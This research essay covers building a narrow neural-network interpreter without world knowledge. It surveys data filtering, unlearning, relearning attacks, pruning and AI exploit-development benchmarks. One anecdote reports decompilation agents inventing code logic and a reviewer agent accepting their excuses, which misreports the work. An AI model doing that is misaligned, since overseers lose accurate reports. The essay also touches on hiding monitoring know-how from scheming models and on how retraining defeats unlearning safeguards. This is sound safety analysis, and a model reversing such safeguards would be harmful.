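Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, measured how much models rely on remembered facts by giving them the same problems with real and invented names. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and generated two sets of more than 6,000 linked documents. In the set with invented names, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The sentences and the links between documents stay the same.

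One task is to answer questions that combine two to four facts, such as who gave their name to the city where a certain actor was born. The other is to get from one document to another by following links. Gu and colleagues define the advantage from remembered facts as the score with real names minus the score with invented ones. For GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, the results were:

| Task | Real names | Invented names | Advantage |
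|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| Questions, one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Questions, repeated searches | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| Questions, necessary documents supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |
| Following links, seeing only the links | 50.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 |
| Following links, seeing whole pages | 52.3 | 30.6 | 21.7 |

The question scores measure how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer, and the link-following scores are success rates. Without documents, three other models scored 15.5 to 19.8 points higher on the questions with real names than with invented ones. When given the necessary documents, they instead scored 4.9 to 10.3 points higher with the invented names. Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts can distract a model from the documents.

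Remembered facts therefore didn't help when the model already had all the information, but they helped a lot when it had to decide where to look. A model that knows Ghent is in Belgium can guess that a page about Ghent will lead towards Brussels. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, 48% of its steps mentioned something it had not yet encountered. Part of the advantage on questions came from the search tool, which found fewer of the right documents when the names were invented.

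An interpreter that reads a small network's full weights has the information it needs. It can't examine everything in a large language model, so it has to choose where to look, and knowledge of the world helps it choose. If the subject model answers "Austin", for example, an interpreter that knows Austin is the capital of Texas can look for a feature for Texas. An interpreter without that knowledge might eventually find the same feature, after many more experiments.

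But SynthWorlds removes only facts about named things. Its invented world still has universities and elections, and the models know what these are, so the experiment can't show how well a model would do if it didn't know what a university is.

### A possible training set

Together, these results suggest that a narrow interpreter's training data should contain many kinds of generated network, along with worked explanations of their parts.

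| Material | What it would teach | What it would omit |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and generated code, with explanations | Linear algebra, Fourier analysis, programming | Real software and most facts about the world |
| Single parts of networks with known functions | Recognising common mechanisms | How the parts work together |
| Networks compiled from random programs | Complete descriptions that are known to be right | The messy weights of trained networks |
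| Small networks trained to imitate random programs | Messy weights, and different ways to do one task | A guaranteed description of the mechanism |
| Questions about what a change to a network will do | Testing causal claims | Names for what the parts represent |

Suppose the generator writes a program that outputs 1 if the first and last symbols of a string match, and 0 otherwise. The developer compiles it into one network and trains several others to give the same outputs. The interpreter receives one of these networks and has to write a program that does the same thing. It also has to predict how the output will change if someone replaces a given activation with one from another run. A computer can check both answers by running the program and the network, so the interpreter doesn't have to learn what people find convincing.

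Existing collections of programs are far too small to train an interpreter from scratch. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes one with 121 programs and another with 86. Thurnherr and Riesen generated 533,000 by repeatedly applying one of five basic RASP functions to the input and to earlier results. But when they checked 10,000 of these programs on 1,000 inputs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program. The collection is therefore much less varied than its size suggests, and a developer would need to remove many of the duplicates.

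Networks trained to imitate a program are harder, because they may do the task in a different way. The program would then describe what the network computes but not how. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues can rewrite some small trained networks as programs, which would supply the missing descriptions. But their method works best on networks that have learned short, general programs, so the interpreter would be trained mostly on easy cases. On the other networks, it could be tested by having it predict the effects of changes to them. This test is imperfect, because interventions have sometimes supported a wrong account, as they did for the networks that combine rearrangements.

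The biggest omission is anything like a language model, which has millions of features for things in the world. A developer could partly make up for this by training small language models on invented text like that of SynthWorlds. The interpreter could then practise on a model that has memorised who founded the fictional University of Metrovale, and learn how networks store such facts without learning any real ones. The developer would also know exactly which facts were in that model's training text.

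A model trained on all this would probably become very good at reading small generated networks, given how well Hassid and colleagues' models did on mathematics and code. We have much less reason to expect that it could also read a language model with billions of weights. Thurnherr and Riesen left even the step from compiled weights to trained ones for future work, so that step should be tested first.

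### Can a model learn language without facts?

The interpreter could give all its answers as programs and predictions, without using English. But explanations in words seem to help models learn mathematics, and people would find it easier to work with an interpreter that can explain its answers in words. Teaching it a language might therefore be worthwhile, provided that this didn't also teach it the facts the developer wants to exclude.

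Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They compared it with a model of the same design trained on modern web pages. The two performed similarly on language understanding and numerical tasks, but talkie scored lower on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its overall deficit. A model can evidently learn English well without learning modern facts, but talkie learned the facts of 1930 instead.

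Researchers tested a series of models trained on text from before 1931, giving them examples of Python functions and 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved only problems that needed a single line or a small change to an example. One of them, talkie, was given the code for a cipher that shifts each letter forward by five places, and wrote the code to reverse it by changing a plus sign to a minus. A developer training a narrow interpreter from scratch would have to add programming and mathematics to the training data.

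Keeping facts out was also difficult. Despite filtering, talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Some documents were misdated, and some old books had modern introductions. Levine and colleagues also used Claude models to train talkie to hold a conversation, and they acknowledge that this gave it some modern habits. A narrow interpreter trained on explanations from a general model could pick up knowledge in the same way.

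Another approach is to make the model smaller and store its facts elsewhere. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact model that does well on mathematics after training on 40 billion distinct tokens, and proposes combining such models with a separate store of knowledge. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) trains a small model and its knowledge store together. In one example, the model has 160 million parameters for reasoning and common knowledge, and the store has 4.6 billion for rarer facts. A developer could withhold the store from an interpreter, but the interpreter would still have the common knowledge.

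Replacing the names in modern text, as in SynthWorlds, would remove more of the particular facts. The interpreter could learn to write about cities without learning about any real one. But it would still learn that cities have mayors and that people sometimes lie, because a model can hardly learn to use the words "mayor" and "lie" without learning something about mayors and lying.

How much this matters depends on what the developer is worried about. An interpreter trained in English on books published before 1931 would start out with no knowledge of software exploits or how companies train language models. But those books cover flattery and fraud at length, so the interpreter would be a poor choice for a developer who mainly fears manipulation.

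## Leaving knowledge out of a broad model, or removing it later

A developer who doubts that narrow training can produce an expert could start from broad training instead. Data filtering removes chosen material from the training data, so the model never learns it. Unlearning removes the chosen knowledge from the model after it has trained on everything. Researchers have mostly used both methods to remove one dangerous subject from a model while keeping the rest of its knowledge.

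### Hiding words during training

Most filters accept or reject whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to show truly dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in, and tried to remove it while keeping related subjects such as biology. The method has four steps:

1. Label the tokens in a sample of documents. Rathi and Radford took a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B, had Claude models describe its features and pick out the medical ones, and kept 600. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
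2. Train a cheap classifier on these labels, because running the autoencoder on all the training data would cost too much. The classifier uses two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards. It needs the words on both sides because "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security.
3. Run the classifier over the training data and flag the medical tokens.
4. Mask or remove the flagged tokens. With masking, the model still reads a flagged token but learns nothing from trying to predict it. With removal, a placeholder also replaces the token, so the model never sees it.

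Filtering whole documents is wasteful by comparison. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical. Document filtering also misses a lot, since 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token. A model can learn from such scattered text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English pages, but the model picked up some French from phrases quoted in them.

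To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford calculated a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for removing documents. The token-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The gap in loss is much smaller than the gap in compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. A factor of 7,000 is almost 13 doublings, so if each doubling cut the loss by 3%, an unfiltered model with the same compute as the filtered one would have a loss about a third lower.

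The figure also appears to be an extrapolation. Compute rose roughly with the square of model size in these experiments, so the smallest unfiltered model, with 61 million parameters, would have used about 1/900 of the compute of the largest. But the slowdown grew steadily with model size, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to filter data for a much larger model.

The filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, and as well on other sciences and non-science subjects. Their written answers were often fluent nonsense. One answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism. Another, to a question about how to tell a cold from Covid, was about temperatures below freezing.

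An interpreter with a gap in its knowledge might make up labels in the same way, but it may be possible to teach it to recognise the gap. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. A simple classifier using the filtered models' activations could also distinguish medical words from other words almost as well as one using the unfiltered model's. It was much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models were separating words they had trained on from words they hadn't. An interpreter that could do this could identify which features to pass to someone else for naming, though it might not be able to identify the right expert.

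Filtering has to start early. It was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered. A developer therefore can't apply it to a finished general model and has to pretrain again. Small increases in labelling errors also made filtering much less effective, although a stricter threshold could partly make up for them.

### Trying to put the knowledge back

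A filtered model may do badly on a test of the removed subject and still be easy to teach. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Deep Ignorance*, using models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on data from which they had filtered text related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version sent such documents from the final stage to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and they found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

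O'Brien and colleagues tested for the missing knowledge with the biology part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues published in 2024. The questions cover knowledge that is related to such weapons but harmless in itself. WMDP became a standard test for unlearning, but a model can score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In another version, they showed the model one answer at a time and measured the probability it assigned to each. The filtered models scored at chance on that version.

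This flaw also affects the working definition of separation, which requires an ignorant interpreter to score close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. On a badly made test, an interpreter that knows nothing about the subject could still score far above 25%. A better baseline would be the score of a similar model that had never trained on the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about it, which took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs. The models were still substantially resistant to learning it. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after training, usually failed within a few hundred steps.

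O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not a lot, and that anyone who can run 100 can probably run many more. They expect good training material to be harder to get, since creating WMDP and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000. That difficulty is of little help to a developer who wants an interpreter to know nothing about the world in general, because anyone can download an encyclopedia and train the model on it.

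Filtering also didn't stop a model from using knowledge in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A developer could therefore give an ignorant interpreter a reference text for one job and delete it afterwards. But the interpreter could also use whatever else it came across in its work.

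Filtering seems to work better for facts than for general tendencies. When other researchers had earlier removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better when the knowledge is precise and few documents contain it. A model can learn the details of a laboratory technique only from certain papers, but it can pick up rudeness almost anywhere. Manipulation is probably more like rudeness. Stories, advertisements and ordinary arguments all show people influencing one another, so a filter would have to remove much of what people write.

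### Models that stop at 1913 or 1930

Training a model only on old text leaves out many subjects at once. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books. They compared it with talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, and with models trained on modern text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school science questions and on a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25% on each.

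| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier science | Harder science | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

The old-text models are weak for their size only partly because they lack facts. They were also trained on much less text than a modern model like Qwen, and a lot of it was badly scanned. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on transcriptions by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software made fewer mistakes but sometimes inserted modern facts into the transcriptions.

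Programming offers a better comparison. In *talkie-1930-coder*, ricdomolm trained talkie on 100,000 worked examples of software agents fixing bugs, and gave the same training to a counterpart that had first learned from web text. Both then attempted 446 repair tasks from real software projects. Over repeated runs, talkie solved an average of 4.48% and the counterpart 5.75%, with overlapping margins of error. Before this training, talkie could write only the simplest Python functions. So on these tasks, talkie did nearly as well as its counterpart, despite starting with no knowledge of digital computers.

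The scores are so low, however, that they may hide a larger difference. Both models might have failed a task that needed more knowledge. The worked examples must also have taught talkie a lot about modern software. Even so, the result suggests that one could build an interpreter by teaching a model language from old books, then using worked examples to teach it to read networks. Nobody would have to filter the modern web, and the model would start with stronger general language ability than one trained only on mathematics and code.

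The worked examples would need care, because they are likely to come from modern models. Luo and colleagues faced a similar problem when they taught TypewriterLM to answer questions. They accepted an answer only if all its words came from a passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". A program discarded answers that broke this rule, allowing for scanning errors and small changes in word endings. Claude Opus wrote questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for modern knowledge. A developer could apply the same rule to explanations of networks, with a list of permitted technical terms in place of the old passage.

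Luo and colleagues also used a test of ignorance that doesn't require the model to answer questions. They gave the model a sentence describing a historical event and its date, and measured how surprising it found the text:

surprise in bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes

A model that gave a 20-byte text a probability of one in a million would score about 1 bit per byte. The old-text models gave lower probabilities, and so scored higher, on descriptions of events after their cutoff dates, while the score for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed fairly flat. A developer could use this measure to look for leaked knowledge in an interpreter that can read English but hasn't been trained to take multiple-choice tests. The developer would need to compare the scores with a modern model's, as was done here, because some descriptions are harder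 to predict than others due to their wording.

### What unlearning leaves in the weights

Unlearning is cheaper than filtering because the developer can start from a finished model. Li and colleagues introduced one method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), along with WMDP. It scrambles the model's activations on unwanted text and tries to leave them unchanged on other text. During a short period of extra training, it minimises

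‖*h*ᵤ − *c* · *r*‖² + α‖*h*ₖ − *h*ₖ⁰‖²

Here *h*ᵤ is the model's activation at a middle layer on unwanted text, *r* is a random direction chosen in advance, and *c* sets how far to push *h*ᵤ in that direction. The activation on text to keep is *h*ₖ, and *h*ₖ⁰ is its value before unlearning. The first term drives all unwanted text towards the same meaningless activation, which leaves later layers little usable information. The second term penalises changes to the activations on text to keep, and α sets the weight of that penalty.

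The relearning test measures how much knowledge remains. Rathi and Radford used RMU to remove medical knowledge from unfiltered models, then trained both the RMU models and the filtered models on medical text until they predicted it as well as an untouched model. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained with tokens removed from the data needed 13 times as much retraining text as the RMU models. Models trained with tokens masked needed 3 times as much, and models trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as much.

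The filtered models are the control for the relearning test, because they had learned very little medicine to begin with. If RMU had erased the medical knowledge, the model treated with it should have needed about as much text to recover as the filtered models needed to learn. It recovered much faster, so much of the knowledge must still have been in its weights. Before retraining, its loss on medical text was far higher than theirs, about three times that of the model trained with token removal, but most of that difference disappeared within the first few steps. RMU changes only three layers, and retraining probably just has to undo the diversion there.

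Rathi and Radford also found that larger models recover with proportionally less text, and more steeply so for RMU than for filtering. If this trend continues, unlearning with RMU would be least reliable in the large models most likely to make good interpreters.

Sometimes the knowledge comes back without anyone trying to restore it. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that changes a model's activations on unwanted text so that they are at right angles to the original ones. The protection rapidly wore off when they trained the resulting models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons. The filtered models gained no knowledge of biological weapons from the same training. These results fit Shone and Dunlap's conclusion that most methods for unlearning cybersecurity knowledge hide it rather than remove it.

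If a developer applies unlearning before training the model to read networks, that training might restore the suppressed knowledge, even if the training data contains no facts about the subject. Applying unlearning last avoids this but might damage the model's ability to read networks. In either case, the developer would have to repeat the relearning test after the final stage of training.

Unlike filtering, circuit breaking made the models worse at using hazardous information from their prompts, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining the two. But none of their defences worked against someone who both retrained the model and put the relevant text in the prompt.

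Another way to deal with hidden knowledge is to train a new model. Rathi and Radford describe work by Lee and colleagues (2025), who unlearned a subject in one model and then trained a second to imitate its outputs, a procedure known as distillation. Because the second model starts from random weights, it can't copy a fact that the first still stores but no longer shows in its outputs. Lee and colleagues found that the second model could match one trained only on harmless data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the models in that study had at most 500 million parameters, and the retraining attacks lasted at most 500 steps.

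To build an interpreter, a developer could distill more selectively, using only an expert model's answers to questions about networks. The fresh model would then have reason to learn about cooking only when the answers mention it, as they do when the expert labels the features of a language model. Distillation passes on whatever the answers reveal, so the developer would have to limit them to structural accounts or check them for facts, perhaps with a vocabulary rule like that of Luo and colleagues.

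### Cutting a network down to one skill

Pruning starts with a skill to keep and deletes neurons that contribute little to it, whereas filtering and unlearning start with a list of knowledge to leave out or remove. Pruning therefore seems much closer to what is needed for an AI that can read neural networks but knows little else.

Michaud and colleagues tried this on small networks that had learned two separate groups of parity tasks. They measured how much removing each neuron changed the loss on the group they wanted to keep, then pruned the neurons whose removal changed it least. After pruning as many as they could without losing the wanted skill, they could often recover part of the unwanted one with a little retraining. The two skills shared neurons, so keeping one preserved some of the other. How entangled the skills were varied between training runs, and in some runs they were separate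 enough for pruning to remove the unwanted one for good.

Michaud and colleagues got better results by first training the networks further on the wanted tasks with a penalty called group lasso. It treats the weights going in and out of a neuron as a group, and adds this to the loss:

λ × (sum over all neurons of √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds 5λ, and one with weights 0.3 and 0.4 adds 0.5λ. Reducing either neuron's total by 0.1 saves the same amount, so the pressure on a neuron doesn't ease off as it shrinks. Neurons that the wanted tasks don't need tend to go all the way to zero. After 10,000 steps of this, Michaud and colleagues could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

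They then pruned a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to keep its ability to predict Python code. Pruning followed by retraining needed less data than training a small model from scratch or distilling one from a larger Llama. But after retraining, it made little difference whether they had pruned the least important neurons or random ones. That suggests the model has no distinct set of Python neurons, at least none that this method can find. They didn't test what else the pruned models could still do, so the models may have kept knowledge unrelated to Python.

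Michaud and colleagues argue that if a model's abilities come from a large collection of specialised circuits, it should be possible to move the relevant circuits into a smaller network. If they come from a single general algorithm, it may be hard to make a narrow system as strong as a general one. The ability to read neural networks could depend on both. Multiplying weight matrices to find a copying head might use a few specialised circuits, while deciding which experiment to run next might use most of the model.

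### From one missing subject to one remaining skill

The successful experiments with modern text removed a small part of what a model would otherwise have learned. An interpreter without world knowledge would have to lose nearly everything and keep one skill, and there is some evidence that filters harm a model's other abilities well before that point. Rathi and Radford varied their filter to flag between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Stricter filters removed more medical knowledge but also made the models worse at everything else. A filter that removed most facts about the world would leave little except mathematics, code and grammar, so the developer would in effect be training a narrow model from scratch.

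Filtering is more promising when a developer wants an interpreter to be ignorant of only one subject. The main difficulty is that it can also weaken the model's knowledge of related subjects. Removing medicine made the models slightly worse at biology, because the two overlap. Rathi and Radford suggest that developers might also filter text about how people test and monitor AI systems, to make it harder for a model to scheme. Most models would lose little else. But for an interpreter, the related subject is interpretability itself, and many papers that explain how to read a network also discuss how to catch a deceptive one. Filtering tokens would help, since it could keep the method in such a paper and hide the passages about testing. Someone would still have to decide what an interpreter needs to know about networks.

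None of these experiments tested whether a model could still do interpretability work after filtering or unlearning. Models with 1.8 or 6.9 billion parameters, trained this briefly, would probably make poor research agents even with the missing knowledge. Researchers could still use them for the comparison suggested earlier, between an explainer that knows biology and one that doesn't. O'Brien and colleagues have released models close to what this comparison needs, one trained on unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions of it.

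A researcher could take one model whose training data had virology filtered out and one whose data was unfiltered, train both on the same labelled features, none of them about virology, and then have both label new features. If the filtered model did worse only on virology features, the researcher could add a textbook chapter on virology to both prompts and see whether the gap closed. If it also did worse on unrelated topics such as law or sport, losing one subject would have harmed its general ability to label features, and an interpreter that lacked nearly every subject would probably be much worse.

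## Whether skill at reading networks brings skill at security exploits

Most interpretability agents write programs to run their experiments, and security overlaps with programming. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit uses that flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't. An attacker needs to be able to both find vulnerabilities and develop exploits, which Epoch AI treats as separate capabilities.

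### Two kinds of reverse engineering

The comparison between reading a network and recovering a program's source code is more than a figure of speech. FanGamesDB's *How a game gets decompiled* (2026) describes how hobbyists recover the code of an old video game:

1. Find out which compiler the original programmers used, and with which settings.
2. Split the finished game into small pieces, and check that they can be reassembled into the original.
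3. Choose one function and write source code that seems to do the same thing.
4. Compile that code and compare the result with the original, then revise until every byte matches.

People who read neural networks and people who look for security flaws both start with a mass of undocumented detail, pick out a part, guess what it does and test the guess, but they work with different materials.

| | Compiled program | Trained network |
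|---|---|---|
| Raw material | Machine instructions and stored data | Weights and activations |
| Origin of the details | Programmers and a compiler | Training |
| Useful background | Processors, compilers, network protocols, known flaws | Linear algebra, statistics, how networks learn |
| Testing a guess | Recompile and compare, or run the program on a chosen input | Change a weight or activation and observe the output |
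| Standard of success | Identical bytes, or an attack that works | Usually a matter of degree |

Someone could have all the knowledge needed for reading networks and none of the knowledge needed for security exploits, or the reverse. The two jobs share a way of working, and possibly the general ability that makes a person or model good at it.

### AI and the source code of games

AI now does the first kind of reverse engineering very well. Koebler's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) reports that the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced its closure in October. Its administrator wrote that a moderately sized game used to take several volunteers years, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* adds that AI was often finishing projects that volunteers had already worked on for five or six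 years. It also stresses that matching bytes gives an agent a pass-or-fail check it can repeat for hours without a person.

One project shows how much that check matters. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes using AI agents to rebuild a first-person shooter. In the first month, four agents decompiled about 80% of the game, which started up and loaded its maps. Their code was very readable, but much of it was wrong because they had invented some of the logic and left out parts they considered unnecessary. One of the four was supposed to review the others' work, but it often accepted the excuses in their comments. Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic test of whether each function matched the original. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, 83% of the game's functions now match byte for byte.

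Interpretability agents also produce explanations that read well but are wrong, and they seldom have such a strict test to catch the errors. The right answer is known for networks compiled with Tracr, but not for language models. An agent that learned to decompile games by repeatedly running a perfect check might therefore struggle with networks, even if both tasks require similar reasoning.

Astra is good at both decompiling games and reading small networks. This is only weak evidence that one skill produces the other, because Astra is good at most things.

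### Exploit skill without exploit training

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited its release, largely because the model was good at developing exploits. Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026) reports that Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for security, and that the company attributed the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. In one test on Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

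*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Mythos Preview's results on public benchmarks. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine through 21 of them, and no other model did so even once with the standard tools. On ExploitGym, which covers a wider range of software, it succeeded on 157 tasks within two hours, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found Mythos Preview more capable than earlier models, particularly in multi-step simulated attacks.

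Later Claude models offer a better test of Anthropic's explanation. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company says that it intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares both models with Mythos 5, with safeguards turned off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
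| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: attempts with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

OSS-Fuzz requires the model to discover flaws in open-source software, while ExploitBench and the Firefox test start from known flaws. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack.

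The rise from 2 complete exploits to 99 is the most important result here for a narrow interpreter. Neither Opus model was deliberately trained on such tasks, so better general ability seems to have been enough. But both had learned from the internet, which includes plenty of writing about security. The comparison therefore suggests that a model can produce exploits without having practised, but it doesn't show whether a model could do so without having read about them.

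### Attempts to hold the skill down

Anthropic made a more direct attempt with Claude Opus 4.7, which it released soon after announcing Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that Anthropic experimented during training with reducing some cybersecurity capabilities while leaving others alone. The new model was clearly better than Opus 4.6 at coding, and its score on a test of reading office documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. The blogger thezvi writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that its cybersecurity skill was similar to that of Opus 4.6.

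Exploit skill usually rises with general ability, so its staying level suggests that the attempt had some effect. Measuring the size of that effect would require a second Opus 4.7 trained without the attempt. Exploit skill also did not stay level on every test. In a test on smart contracts, which are programs that control money on a blockchain, Cheng and colleagues found one contract that only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview could exploit.

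Simply leaving cybersecurity tasks out of training may also have held Opus 5 back. It equals or beats Mythos 5 on many tests of other abilities and comes close to it at finding vulnerabilities, but is well behind at exploiting them. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes this weakness partly to the missing training. However, the UK institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated computer networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5. In eight of ten attempts, it completed an attack on one of the networks, though none of them had defenders who could respond.

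Anthropic relies on safeguards to control the skill that remains. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model, and Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks. For Opus 5, a small program checks the model's activations for signs of harmful cybersecurity use and passes suspicious conversations to a second model that can block them. The safeguards let users look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to need to search compiled programs. These safeguards would not count as separation under the working definition, because the skill is still in the weights.

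Unlearning studies report more complete success, but mostly on a different measure. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) trains a model to do badly on WMDP's questions about offensive cybersecurity and well on ordinary questions about computing. The model's WMDP score fell greatly, with little change in its computing score. But these are multiple-choice questions, so a low score doesn't show that the model can no longer write a working exploit. And as Shone and Dunlap found, such knowledge is often only hidden in models that seem to have lost it.

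The choice of text to unlearn also matters. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) tried an existing collection named after CTFTime, a website about hacking competitions, and found that unlearning it caused a large drop in general ability. A collection generated by a language model did about as well as one compiled by experts. The competition material may have contained so much ordinary programming that the model lost some of its ordinary programming ability too.

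### Why a skill is harder to remove than facts

A known vulnerability is a fact about one program. A model learns about it from a limited number of documents, which a developer can look for and filter out. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) similarly removes the influence of chosen code, such as copyrighted programs. It makes the model less likely to produce that code while preserving the relative probabilities of everything else, and the model keeps its general ability to write programs.

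Developing an exploit requires several skills, including reading unfamiliar code, working out what a program holds in memory, thinking of inputs its author didn't expect, and running experiments until something works. Programmers use all of these skills when they fix bugs. A model trained without texts about security would therefore still learn nearly all of them, and filtering out everything that teaches them would remove most of programming. Michaud and colleagues' networks learned a hard parity task by practising its easier components, and a model may learn to develop exploits in much the same way.

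Mythos Preview's results on smart contracts show that a list of excluded facts would help little. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 vulnerabilities first reported after all the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, so it can't have been repeating published attacks on them. On ExploitBench, it also carried out a plan that one of the benchmark's creators had once discussed and dismissed as too complex. That researcher knew of no public information about the technique.

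The skill is also hard to find in a finished model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, 2026) describes a model's knowledge as entangled and spread across its parameters, which makes even facts difficult to remove. Rathi and Radford say that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. When a skill is made of ordinary parts, the developer also has the problem of deciding what to remove.

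Opus 5's results suggest that some parts of security skill may be easier to limit than others. Opus 5 almost equalled Mythos 5 at finding flaws, which is everyday work for programmers, but was much weaker at building exploits, which few programmers ever do. Leaving out specialised practice may therefore limit the specialised part of the skill, at least until general ability makes up for it.

### An interpreter that does not write code

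If exploit skill comes from programming, an interpreter could perhaps work without knowing how to program. People would write a fixed set of tools for it, for example to record activations, swap them between runs, multiply weight matrices or apply a Fourier transform. The interpreter would choose a tool and its inputs, read the results and decide what to try next.

An AI limited to fixed tools might lose less than one would expect. Astra named games and shapes without running any code, and Haklay and colleagues' agent gained little from choosing its own experiments. Fixed tools would also prevent the coding errors that spoiled many experiments in Khan and colleagues' tests.

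The main loss would be experiments that nobody had anticipated. For example, an interpreter with an ordinary Fourier transform but no tool for reordering its inputs would have been unable to analyze the networks that multiply modulo a prime until someone added one. Research on large language models would probably run into this problem often, and Astra relied on Python in all its work on those models.

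One compromise would be to let the interpreter write programs in a very limited language. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler writes RASP, which has no files, network connections or memory addresses. An interpreter that knew only RASP could describe an algorithm precisely, or combine simple operations into a new analysis, but it couldn't write code that attacks a browser. So the interpreter may not need to avoid code altogether, as long as its training includes no ordinary software.

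This limit has to apply to training as well as tools. A general model that can only call fixed tools still knows how to program, and anyone who obtained its weights could give it a computer to work on. The developer would therefore have to train a narrow model instead of starting from a general one.

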